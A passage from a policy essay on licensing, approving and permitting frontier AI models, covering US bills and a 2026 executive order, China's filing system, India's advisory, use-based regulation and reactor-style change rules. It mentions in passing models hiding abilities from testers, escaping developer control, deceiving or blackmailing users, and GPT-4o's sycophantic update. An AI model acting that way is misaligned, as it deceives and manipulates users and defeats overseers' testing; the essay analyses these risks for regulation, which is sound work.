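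The bill doesn't settle when a developer may release its model either. A developer might argue that it is participating as soon as it signs up, and release its model the next day. The department might reply that participation includes waiting for the tests to finish. The bill sets no deadline for the tests, so on that reading, officials could block a model by being slow to finish them.

The definition of "deploy" covers both selling access to a system and releasing it as open source, although the two call for different evidence. The compute threshold would also be hard to change, because the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution.

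The bill makes more sense as a way to gather evidence. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to recommend to Congress a permanent system of federal oversight, including any certification or licensing that the test results supported. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Carpenter and Ezell wanted regulators to learn before they licensed, and the program would be one way to do that, provided that no dangerous model appeared in the meantime.

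### Executive Order 14409

The Trump administration's testing plan began with Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. The administration nearly issued an executive order in May, then pulled it over fears that it would hold back American AI, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), an interview with lawyers at Cravath, Swaine & Moore. The final version cut the period for government review from 90 days to 30.

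The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order President Trump signed on June 2, gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A model that was excellent at designing biological viruses but poor at hacking would apparently not count.

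The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers could ask the government whether a model was covered, give the government access to a covered model, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would get the model early. Early access was meant to let operators of critical infrastructure find and fix weaknesses before attackers had the same model.

Trump's executive order on frontier AI sets a period of up to 30 days for government access before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners. It does not specify how long the public should wait after the partners get access. Many people misread this period. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026), for example, describes it as 30 days before public release.

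Under one clause, nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing AI models. The clause limits only what that section authorizes and leaves the government's other legal powers unchanged, so it is narrower than a promise not to restrict models. Another clause states that the order creates no right enforceable in court, so a company could hardly sue on the basis of the first clause.

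Some in Congress thought the order too weak. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, called it a step in the right direction but complained that its voluntary nature "lacks real teeth." His office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026) called for requiring developers to share models that have dangerous abilities with the government and the relevant infrastructure operators before releasing them. The statement was not a bill, and it didn't explain what the government could do if it objected to a model. A sharing requirement would alert officials to the danger, but they would need a separate power to act on it.

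### Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6

Ten days later, on June 12, the government used another of its powers when the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's latest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after concerns that users could jailbreak them. According to the Cravath lawyers, the directive required Anthropic to suspend access for foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

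Mythos 5 became available again on June 26 to more than 100 approved American organizations and government agencies. According to the company's dates in The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the government lifted the restrictions on June 30 and Anthropic restored access on July 1. The public had gone without Fable 5 for 19 days. Restrictions on Mythos remained for organizations outside the United States, according to Slaughter and May.

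Also on June 26, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview. The company said it had shown the government its plans and the model's abilities, and that at the government's request it was starting with a small group of trusted partners, whose identities it had shared with the government. Sam Altman called this "bad news" because OpenAI had planned a wide launch that day. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light". OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, 13 days after the preview began.

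OpenAI gave the government access to GPT-5.6 first, then trusted partners, then the public, in much the sequence that the order describes. But officials didn't finish designing the framework until August 1, more than three weeks after OpenAI had released the model.

The White House then declined to disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them, Constantin (2026) reported on August 3 in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. Officials previewed the framework to selected technology companies, but smaller and open-source developers mostly missed out. In September, more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked for it to be published, arguing that secrecy favors the largest laboratories, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Their complaint is fair, because a small developer can't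 prepare for a review when it doesn't know what the reviewers look for, or even whether its model is covered.

There may be good reasons to keep part of the approval process secret. Publishing a list of hacking tests would let developers train for them and might give attackers ideas. Those are reasons to withhold the test questions and perhaps the exact threshold, but not the deadlines, the names of the agencies or the way to ask for a second opinion.

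### Whether the government was licensing models

The administration described companies' cooperation as voluntary. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presented the June order as a way to promote innovation and protect critical infrastructure. It also contrasted the administration's work "hand-in-hand with American industry" with what it called the Biden administration's top-down approach. Officials asked OpenAI for a limited preview, and OpenAI agreed. The export controls addressed a specific security problem, and the government lifted them within three weeks.

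Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration now decides what standards frontier models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can use them. In his view, no single step amounted to licensing, but the steps together did. The government had just forced a competitor's best models offline, so OpenAI had good reason to treat a government request as an order.

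The export controls resembled a license because they made it unlawful to give foreign nationals access to two named models until the government decided otherwise. GPT-5.6 is a weaker example, because no known order would have made a wide launch unlawful. OpenAI could have refused and accepted the risk. Conner is persuasive about why it didn't, but he goes too far when he writes that the July green light formalized government approval, since one news report about one model is little evidence of a formal process.

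The government's action in June lacked most of the procedure that normally comes with a license. It had no published standard, no application and no deadline for a decision. In comments on a House bill, LawAI objects that the government was apparently caught by surprise and improvised a response under powers designed for other purposes, without due process for the company. LawAI considers this a serious problem even if the decision was right. Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

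Calling the arrangement voluntary has a practical drawback even for people who support it, because an administration that relies on requests needs the company to agree. A company with less to lose than OpenAI might not. A regulator with a licensing law could refuse to approve a model and defend the refusal in court.

### Proposals for a power to block

In September, Senate negotiators were working on a law that would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge the decision in federal court. Majority leader John Thune, a Republican, led the talks with Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays Reuters' reporting, says the draft would also require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would override state AI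 laws. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the senators were debating whether the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps. By mid-September, they had not published a text and were still arguing about who would run the safety tests.

A power to block differs from a license because the company may release a model unless officials stop it. This saves a lot of work on harmless models. But officials have to know about a model in time to block it, so the law would also need to require advance notice. Otherwise, a company could publish a model's weights on Friday evening and receive the blocking order on Monday, when thousands of people already had copies.

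Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would give the government a much narrower power. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which cites Politico, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model. The judge could do so only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other part of the government could suspend a model.

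The company's draft, apparently a response to events in June, would give developers much better protection against an arbitrary order, but its "imminent" standard would be difficult to meet before release. Officials might have good evidence that a model could help somebody make a weapon but no evidence that anybody was about to try. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but judged it weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

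The House draft that led to the FRONTIER Act relied on private audits after training and gave no federal agency a veto over release, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The version introduced in July allows emergency orders, but Senator Maria Cantwell's October framework comes closer to requiring approval before release. It would bar developers from releasing covered models until an independent audit had confirmed that the models met federal standards, according to Crowell & Moring's *Proposed AI Governance Framework* (2026). The auditor would in effect decide whether a model could be released, as the FDA does for drugs.

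| Proposal | Models covered | What must happen before release | If the government does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvador's design (2024) | Those from the largest AI projects | Approval before large-scale training and again before deployment | The developer has to wait |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (2025) | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The developer joins federal testing and supplies materials | Unclear, since the bill sets no deadline |
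| Order 14409 (June 2026) | Those above a classified threshold for hacking ability | Nothing compulsory | The developer may release |
| Gottheimer's statement (June 2026) | Frontier models with dangerous abilities | The developer shares the model with the government and infrastructure operators | Not specified |
| Senate draft (September 2026) | Those with the most advanced abilities | Reasonable steps against catastrophe; details undecided | The developer may apparently release |
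| Anthropic's draft (October 2026) | Frontier models | Testing by the developer; independent evaluators also review models periodically | The developer may release |
| Cantwell's framework (October 2026) | Covered frontier models | An independent audit against federal standards | The auditor's finding decides |

None of these proposals had become law by early December. The framework was still secret on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that outsiders didn't know which models it covered or whether it restricted sharing models with foreign governments. The administration has meanwhile focused on the voluntary Accord, but the milestones listed in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* include no procedure for approving models. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* welcomes the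 Accord's flexibility but complains that it leaves companies unsure when, how and why the government may intervene. Although Cato generally opposes regulation, its complaint overlaps with Conner's.

The new Congress may be more interested in a power to block deployment. Lau and colleagues report that after the Democrats' victories in November, Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

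### What tests can miss

The main advantage of model approval over a developer license is that the regulator examines the model people will use. If a tester with access to the final version gets it to write a working attack on a hospital's network, the regulator knows there is a problem without having to estimate the company's safety culture.

Finding no dangerous capability is less informative than finding one. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in every 1,000 attempts. Testers who try 100 times have about a 90 percent chance of seeing no success. If users then try 50,000 times, they can expect about 50 successes. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below one in 1,000, the testers would need about 3,000 failures in a row. These figures assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. A computer can automatically check 3,000 attempts to break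 into a server, but a team of biologists would need months to check 3,000 sets of laboratory instructions.

Even that calculation applies only to tasks the testers thought of, using the tools they had at the time. Users have far more time and imagination, and sometimes better scaffolds. In the June episode, concerns about jailbreaks emerged even though Anthropic had presumably tested the safeguards on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before release. A model might also do worse in tests than it could. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill sensibly lists an AI system hiding its abilities among the incidents testers should look for, but a tester can't easily tell a model that is hiding an ability from one that doesn't have it.

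Approval before release also comes too late for some harms, such as the July attack on Hugging Face. Lawmakers responded to that attack by pushing for incident reports and mandatory testing before deployment, according to an article on Rep. Lieu's website. Reporting would have helped people find out sooner, but mandatory testing would not have prevented the attack, because it began during a test. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill covers developers once they take steps to start a training run, but its ban applies only to giving access to people outside the company. A developer could use an untested system internally indefinitely if it answered the department's requests.

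The government would also need people who can do the tests. The Commerce Department's center for testing AI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The center had no permanent leader in November and had stopped publishing its research. Former officials told the news agency that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which critics fear could politicize its findings. The NSA has more money and expertise, but the June order gave it only the hacking tests. If a law treated the government's silence as refusal, the release of every frontier model would depend on a very small office.

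Delay also harms safety, because a model that can find security flaws is useful to the people who repair them. The June order was meant to get such tools to rural hospitals and community banks. OpenAI's 13-day delay with GPT-5.6 is tolerable, but the 90-day review in the administration's earlier draft would have taken up a quarter of the life of a model that its developer replaces after a year. A wait that long would be easier to justify for open weights than for a hosted model.

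## Permitting particular deployments

A model that helps a hospital's security team find vulnerabilities in its network would also help a criminal find them. If a regulator can only approve or refuse the model, it must allow both uses or neither. A deployment permit lets the regulator allow the hospital's use without allowing the criminal's. Who should hold the permit depends on what "deployment" means, and people use the word in at least three senses.

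### Three kinds of deployment

One kind of deployment is a developer offering access to its own model. When Anthropic puts a Claude model in an app or behind an API, it chooses the customers and runs the safeguards, so it would hold the permit. A company that hosts another developer's open-weight model would be in a similar position.

A deployment can also be a product that a different company builds on the model. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, the researcher Benjamin Laufer gives the example of software that summarizes doctors' notes. The model's developer decides how to train and test the model and which general safeguards to add, while the software company decides how to adapt it for clinics, whether a person reviews the summaries and how to catch errors. The software company would hold the permit, since the developer can't anticipate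 every clinical use. But the software company can't easily find flaws inherited from the model.

A deployment permit could cover the use of AI in a regulated field, such as a hospital's use of AI-written patient summaries. In American medicine, the FDA already authorizes devices for an intended use, while states license hospitals and doctors. Software that looks for tumors in a scan generally counts as a device, but software that only handles administrative records generally doesn't. A doctor may also use an authorized device in ways the FDA never reviewed. A permit for AI use could therefore go to the hospital, and the regulator would want to know who checks the summaries and what happens when one leaves out an allergy.

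One patient's note can pass through all three deployments in a few seconds. A regulator could link the permits by letting the developer sell certain functions only to companies that hold their own permits, much as a manufacturer may ship a factory-built reactor only to a licensed site.

### What a permit can specify

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model released with two levels of safeguards. A regulator that approved only the weights would make one decision covering both, but deployment permits would let it decide on each separately. It might grant a broad permit for Fable, on condition that the stricter safeguards stay on, and limit Mythos to named organizations that need what Fable's safeguards block. If Anthropic then loosened Fable's safeguards to match those of Mythos, it would breach the permit even though the weights had not changed.

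OpenAI made a similar division with GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release in September 2026. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Only a small group of testers received the full cyber abilities, Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI chose these limits itself and plans to relax some through a program called Daybreak. Under a permit, it would have to ask the regulator before giving access to a new class of users, and the regulator could first review how the testers had used theirs.

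When the regulator limits who may use a model, it should only set conditions that the company can check. The June export controls depended on users' nationality, which Anthropic couldn't verify. A list of approved organizations is easier to enforce, although it doesn't rule out theft by their employees.

A permit can also limit which tools a model can use. The same model is much less dangerous when it can only answer questions than when it can run programs on the open internet. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) describes five levels of autonomy. At the lowest, a system only responds to prompts. In the middle, it carries out multi-step plans and stops for a person to check them. At the highest, it can acquire resources, start other agents or change how it runs. A permit might allow an accounting firm to use a model up to the middle level, which would rule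 out giving it unsupervised access to the company's bank account.

Toh and Jain would have regulators, or independent bodies working with them, sort AI systems into three tiers of access:

- Systems for learning would have limited abilities, and anyone could use them anonymously or download the weights.
- Systems for exploration would serve researchers and businesses, with identity checks and monitoring that tighten as the systems become more capable.
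- Frontier systems would go only to vetted organizations. The operator would log all use and could slow or cut off a user, and nobody could publicly download the weights.

This proposal would assign each system to the highest tier that its capability, autonomy, field of use or declared purpose indicates. A developer therefore couldn't put a dangerous model in the lowest tier by calling it educational. The proposal would rely mainly on tests for dangerous abilities to separate the upper two tiers, so it would share the main difficulty of model approval, which is that testers can miss an ability.

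Monitoring is the condition most likely to annoy honest users. The developer has to examine requests to notice that somebody is planning an attack, and a hospital's requests contain patients' records. A permit could require the developer to screen requests automatically, have a person read only the flagged ones, and delete the rest after a month. But an attacker who spread the work over many harmless-looking requests might then escape notice.

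### China's filings

China comes closest to running deployment permits at scale. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect in August 2023. Hogue-Spears points out in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built* that these rules attach to services and not to the models behind them. Research and internal tools fall outside the rules, which cover only services that people in China can use. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people must undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities before it opens.

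The law-firm guide by Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, explains that such a provider files twice, once for the algorithm and once for the generative AI service. In practice, filing may differ little from licensing. GMT8 Press reported that Beijing had cut the average filing time to two months (*The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026), which suggests that officials do more than record the filing.

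China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, reports in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) that 1,245 services had completed the national filing by October 31, 2026. Apps that merely call a filed model, for example through an API, register with a local office instead, and 955 had done so by that date. China therefore separates two of the kinds of deployment above, with a full review for the underlying service and a lighter one for products built on it. Apps already in use must display the model's name and its filing or registration number, so an inspector can trace a faulty product to the underlying model.

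These totals have grown quickly, though they count neither models nor companies, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026). Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025) lists 64 filed services in December 2023 and 302 a year later. By the end of February 2026 there were 796, plus 481 registered apps, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*. Over the next eight months the number of filed services rose by 56 percent and the number of registered apps nearly doubled.

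A service can need a separate filing for the way it is offered. etnet's *【ＡＩ】網信辦：新增3款手機端生成式AI服務備案，適用榮耀、小米、階躍手機* (2026) reported that the regulator listed three services that work on phones, from Honor, Xiaomi and StepFun, in September 2026. In November, Apple's AI service completed filing for tablets and laptops too, according to a headline beside Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

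China's rule on changes also focuses on the service. Article 17 of the Interim Measures applies the change procedure from the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. When information in an algorithm filing changes, the provider must update the filing within ten working days of the change. The filing includes the provider's name, the form of the service, its field of use, the type of algorithm and the provider's assessment of its own algorithm. The provider doesn't have to wait for approval before making a change.

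A provider can update a model's weights without changing any of the basic entries in its filing. The regulator's notice records only one changed service filing in September and October 2026, although more than 1,100 services were already on the list. Chinese developers surely updated more than one model in those two months, so most updates apparently don't count as changes to the filing. Under TC260-003, a 2024 technical document that preceded the current national standard, providers were to repeat their own safety assessment after an important update, but they were left to judge which updates were important.

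The system has mainly served to control content. Providers must respect "core socialist values" and keep their services from producing prohibited material, requirements that a government without China's censorship would not want to copy. Hogue-Spears thinks Beijing could easily extend the same procedure to dangerous abilities by requiring developers to disclose what their models can do in hacking or autonomous work, report retraining and new tools more strictly, and accept limits on who gets access. The procedural change is plausible, but officials who can judge whether a chatbot's answer is politically acceptable may not know how to evaluate a test of its hacking ability.

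Enforcement also takes a lot of work. *人工智能月刊* (2026), published by the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that the regulator took action against more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules in the first phase of a 2026 campaign. That is over six times the number of filed services and registered apps combined, though some of these products may have had a filing, since the campaign also targeted illegal content.

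Sending a model abroad can require a separate procedure. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* reported that in October 2026 DeepSeek and MiniMax completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas. A week earlier, the Chinese government had proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would also apply when a company deploys a model containing those technologies outside China.

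### India's advisory

India tried a permission requirement in 2024 and dropped it after two weeks. On March 1, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology sent internet platforms an advisory requiring the government's explicit permission to offer Indian users any AI model that was still under testing or unreliable. It also required a label saying that the model's output might be wrong. About a week earlier, a minister had accused Google of breaking Indian law after its Gemini chatbot answered a question about Prime Minister Narendra Modi.

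The advisory didn't define "unreliable". Every language model makes mistakes, so a cautious lawyer would have told every client to apply. But the ministry had not explained how to apply, what evidence to send or how long a decision would take. The requirement's legal force was also doubtful, because the ministry based it on existing rules about platforms and unlawful content, which contain no approval procedure for AI models.

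Founders and investors objected at once. On March 4 the minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said the requirement was meant for large platforms and not for startups, though the advisory contained no such exemption. On March 15 the ministry replaced the advisory with a version that kept the labeling requirement but no longer required permission.

Requiring a permit for untested models was defensible, but the ministry seems to have announced the prohibition before designing the permit, which would have left companies with nowhere to apply and no way to comply. Chinese providers faced a more intrusive system, but they knew what they had to file.

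### The case for regulating use

People who want to regulate the use of AI point out that one model can do thousands of jobs. The same model might write birthday messages, where a wrong word is harmless, and prescriptions, where it can kill. If the government regulates the model, it has to apply one level of caution to both, whereas regulating prescribing lets it be strict about prescriptions without restricting birthday messages or developers' experiments. The officials who supervise hospitals also already know something about prescriptions, which a new AI agency would have to learn.

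*Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) argues that the organization that authorizes an AI system's action and answers for the result should have the final say over it. A developer may know its model best, but it doesn't know a bank's contracts and internal approvals, or the law where each customer lives. Wang warns of "authority without consequence", where a developer could control decisions whose consequences fall on somebody else.

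Wang finds support for this view in official frameworks from the United States, Singapore, Japan and Canada. The European Union leans more toward regulating developers, but Article 26 of its AI Act still requires organizations that use high-risk systems to arrange human oversight, monitor the systems and keep logs. The conclusion suits Wang, who works for a company and promotes a scheme from an earlier paper for certifying each consequential action. It is still moderate, because Wang would let upstream authorities hold back models with dangerous abilities.

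The argument works best when the user suffers the harm. A bank whose AI agent pays the wrong supplier loses money and will probably fix the problem. If the same agent breaks into another company's network, most of the harm falls on people who never chose to use it. For frontier models, preventing harm to outsiders is a large part of what a license is for.

### Texas HB 1709 and hidden flaws

Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that regulating use can be more burdensome than regulating developers, because far more people use AI than build it. Their main example is HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators seriously considered until mid-March 2025, when it was replaced by HB 149, a narrower bill that became law in June. HB 1709 would have required developers, distributors and business users of AI to write risk management plans and algorithmic impact assessments, which are studies of how a system might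 affect people, but it would not have created a permit.

These duties applied when an AI system made a decision with a "material impact" on a consumer's access to, or the terms of, things like banking, insurance, health care or employment. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that such paperwork might be reasonable for a bank that uses AI to decide on loans. But the bill defined a decision so broadly that it included small choices made before the final one. If an employer advertised a job on social media, the platform's algorithm would decide who saw the advertisement, so the employer might need an impact assessment for the post. Using a chatbot to help write the job description might require one too.

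The employer in Ball and Ramakrishnan's example is a small business, which is an odd choice because they say the bill exempted small businesses. The example works just as well for a hospital chain with 5,000 employees. Its recruiters would have to answer technical questions about an algorithm, some of which experts might struggle to answer, and the easiest response would be to stop using the algorithm. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect senior managers to take over decisions about AI. That would slow the small experiments through which a new technology usually spreads. At least a dozen states considered bills with the same basic framework.

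A permit on the same terms would be more burdensome, since an employer that can now post a job and finish the paperwork later would have to wait for an official's approval first. However, much of this burden comes from one definition, which a legislature could narrow to cover only the final decision to reject an applicant or refuse a loan. It could also limit permits to a short list of dangerous uses. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that legislators could write such a list for frontier AI, because future models may allow uses that nobody has thought of yet.

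Their other objection is harder to fix by redrafting. If training leaves a model with a hidden flaw, such as a tendency to deceive, the people who later use the model generally can't detect it. A hospital can check whether a summary matches the doctor's notes, but not whether the model will behave differently once it has access to the payroll system. The user may even be the victim. If a model blackmails the company using it, it makes little sense to hold that company responsible for failing to notice the danger beforehand.

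This second objection isn't a reason to reject use permits, but it limits what a regulator can expect from them. A hospital can be responsible for how its staff use a model, while responsibility for what the model contains has to fall on someone with access to the training process.

### When the rule binds only the downstream company

A rule for users or product companies may also change how the developer behaves. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to show that a weak safety rule for product companies can make the finished product less safe than no rule would.

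They assume that a model maker moves first and chooses how much to invest in safety and performance. A specialist, such as the medical software company, then builds on the model and can add more of both. Customers pay more for a safer or better product, and the two companies share the revenue in fixed proportions. Each company's costs rise with the square of what it adds, so doubling the effort quadruples the cost. The regulator can set a minimum safety level for either company or both, and enforcement is perfect. If either company would lose money, it drops out and both earn nothing.

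In the simplest version, which leaves out performance, *g* is the safety of the model when the specialist receives it and *s* is the safety of the finished product. If the companies split the revenue evenly and have equal costs, the model maker earns ½*s* − *g*² and the specialist earns ½*s* − (*s* − *g*)². Without regulation, each company earns the most by adding 0.25 to safety, so the finished product's safety is 0.50.

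Suppose the regulator now requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, slightly less than it reached without the rule. The model maker can stop investing in safety altogether. The specialist then has to supply all 0.49, which costs it 0.240 against revenue of 0.245, so it barely stays in business. The model maker loses 0.005 in revenue but saves its entire safety cost of 0.0625. With a minimum just above 0.375, the same thing happens, and the product ends up about a quarter less safe than it was without the rule.

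The table shows what the formulas give for this case and for two stricter rules.

| Minimum safety level | Model maker adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Model maker earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1.00 for the specialist only | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
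| 0.50 for the model maker, 1.00 for the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A strict rule for the specialist alone makes the product safer but leaves the specialist with no profit. When the regulator sets suitable minimums for both companies, both earn more than without regulation. Each would have been willing to invest more if it could trust the other to do the same, and the rule removes the temptation to back out.

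Laufer and colleagues prove that in the safety-only version, some weak rule backfires for any division of revenue between the companies, unless one company takes all of it. When they add performance, the effect persists as long as customers already reward some investment in safety and investments in safety and performance don't interfere with each other too much. The effect also appeared in simulations where the companies could renegotiate their shares after learning the rule.

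The result has limits. If customers paid only for performance, the companies would invest nothing in safety without regulation, and no rule could push them lower. A weak rule here means one set at or below the level of safety the companies would reach anyway. A regulator would presumably aim higher, though it may not know that level. Laufer himself writes in Fast Company Middle East that the model doesn't measure any existing law. HB 1709 would have bound developers too, so the result is not an argument against that bill.

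The assumption I would expect to matter most in practice is that safety is one quantity, which either company can supply.

A medical software company can add a reviewer who catches wrong doses, but it can't remove an AI model's knowledge of how to build a weapon. If the regulator tested the finished product only for wrong doses, nobody would have to deal with that knowledge. Testing for it too would force the model maker to deal with it or lose the sale. Laufer and colleagues' model also leaves out the possibility that a specialist's changes make a product less safe, though they acknowledge that this can happen in fine-tuning.

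A regulator that issues permits to product companies would be wise to place requirements on the model's developer too. It could, for example, refuse a permit for clinical software unless the developer had supplied its test results and promised to report new flaws. China has a limited version of this, since an app qualifies for local registration only if its underlying model has completed the national filing.

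### Before and outside deployment

A deployment permit comes too late to prevent theft during training or accidents in testing, such as the break-ins of July 2026. The risk of being refused a permit may make a developer train its models more carefully, but it has little effect on a company that never plans to sell access.

A legislature could try to close this gap by counting internal use as deployment. The developer would then need a permit before its own engineers let the model write code or run experiments. But engineers find new uses for a model every day, and a regulator could hardly approve each one. It would end up approving the developer's procedures for deciding how its staff may use the model, which are what a developer license covers.

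## Which updates need new permission

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began replacing the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT with one that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI conceded in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that such behavior raises safety concerns, including for mental health. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company had noticed the problem by Sunday, April 27, and changed the model's written instructions late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

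GPT-4o kept its name throughout. If OpenAI had needed government approval for the model, the rule on updates would have determined whether the company needed new permission before April 24. A rule requiring permission for every change would have blocked both the update that made the model flatter users and the repair on Sunday night until the government approved them.

### What can change under the same name

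A developer can alter a model's behavior in at least six ways, and only one of them necessarily alters the weights.

| What changes | Example | Does the checksum of the weights change? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer trains the model further, or rounds its numbers to run it more cheaply | Yes |
| System instructions | The developer rewrites the standing text that the model receives before each conversation | No |
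| Safeguards | The developer loosens a filter that blocks questions about weapons | Only if the safeguard is part of the model's own training |
| Tools | The model gets a web browser or permission to run programs | No |
| Scaffold | New software runs 50 copies of the model at once and combines their work | No |
| Computing time per answer | The model can work on a problem for an hour instead of a minute | No |

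A checksum is good at detecting changes to a model's weights, but it can't show a regulator whether a change is dangerous. If a developer alters one number among hundreds of billions, the new checksum will almost certainly look nothing like the old one, and it will look just as different after a trivial change as after a dangerous one. Rounding the weights changes nearly all of them and may hardly affect the model's answers, while a short round of fine-tuning can teach the model to stop refusing requests.

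The other five changes can matter as much. Ball and Ramakrishnan question whether hundreds of small models working together pose less danger than one large model just because each took less compute to train. The small models' weights would be the same whether they worked alone or together. OpenAI's repair on Sunday night also didn't change the weights. The company has seen cases in which ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the flattery worse, so two people using identical weights could have had different experiences.

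A regulator could also collect separate checksums for the system instructions, the filters, the list of tools and the settings. It would then know which part had changed, but not whether the change was important. The method would also fail if models learned continuously while in use, a possibility that Ball and Ramakrishnan raise, because the weights' checksum would change every few minutes. Regulators of reactors and aircraft instead sort changes mainly by their effects.

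### Eight criteria for reactors

A nuclear plant regularly replaces pumps, rewrites procedures and updates software. Section 50.59 of the NRC's regulations (*Changes, tests, and experiments*, Code of Federal Regulations) lets the plant make such a change without permission if it doesn't require changing the technical specifications, which are operating limits written into the license, and doesn't meet any of eight criteria. The plant applies the criteria by comparing the proposed change with its safety analysis report, which describes the plant and the accidents it must withstand.

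| The plant needs a license amendment first if the change would | A possible counterpart for an AI model |
|---|---|
| 1. Make an accident covered in the report more than minimally more frequent | Users get help with an attack more often |
| 2. Make a malfunction of equipment important to safety more than minimally more likely | A filter misses more requests about weapons |
| 3. Make the consequences of such an accident more than minimally worse | An attack does more damage because the model has more tools |
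| 4. Make the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally worse | The same filter now guards a more capable model |
| 5. Make a different type of accident possible | The model gains a dangerous ability that nobody has assessed |
| 6. Make possible a malfunction with a different result | A filter that used to block everything when it crashed now lets everything through |
| 7. Exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material | The company loosens a fixed limit on network access |
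| 8. Depart from an evaluation method that the report relied on | The company switches to an easier hacking test |

The eighth criterion would be particularly useful for AI because a company that can choose a new test whenever it likes can make a new model look safer than the old one even when it is more dangerous.

The word "minimal" comes from a revision (Federal Register, 1999). Under the previous test, a plant could need approval for any possible increase in the probability of an accident. The revision spared the NRC a good deal of work on trivial changes, but it left open what counted as minimal.

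Very few changes now reach the NRC for approval. Plant staff first screen a proposed change to see whether it could harm the way safety equipment works, and they apply the eight criteria only if it could. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC’s Oversight of 10 CFR 50.59* (2016) gives the agency's estimates for 2015. Each reactor went through about 475 screenings a year, which led to about five full evaluations. The criteria alone led to about one license amendment per site every ten years. At a site with one reactor, that works out to 4,750 screenings and 50 evaluations for every amendment. (Plants also apply for amendments for other reasons, such as changing their technical specifications.)

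The plant must keep a written explanation of why each change didn't need approval and send the NRC summaries at least every two years. In 2016, the agency decided to stop reviewing those summaries and rely on inspectors, who check a sample of the plant's files. The inspectors have found dozens of violations, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC May I?*.

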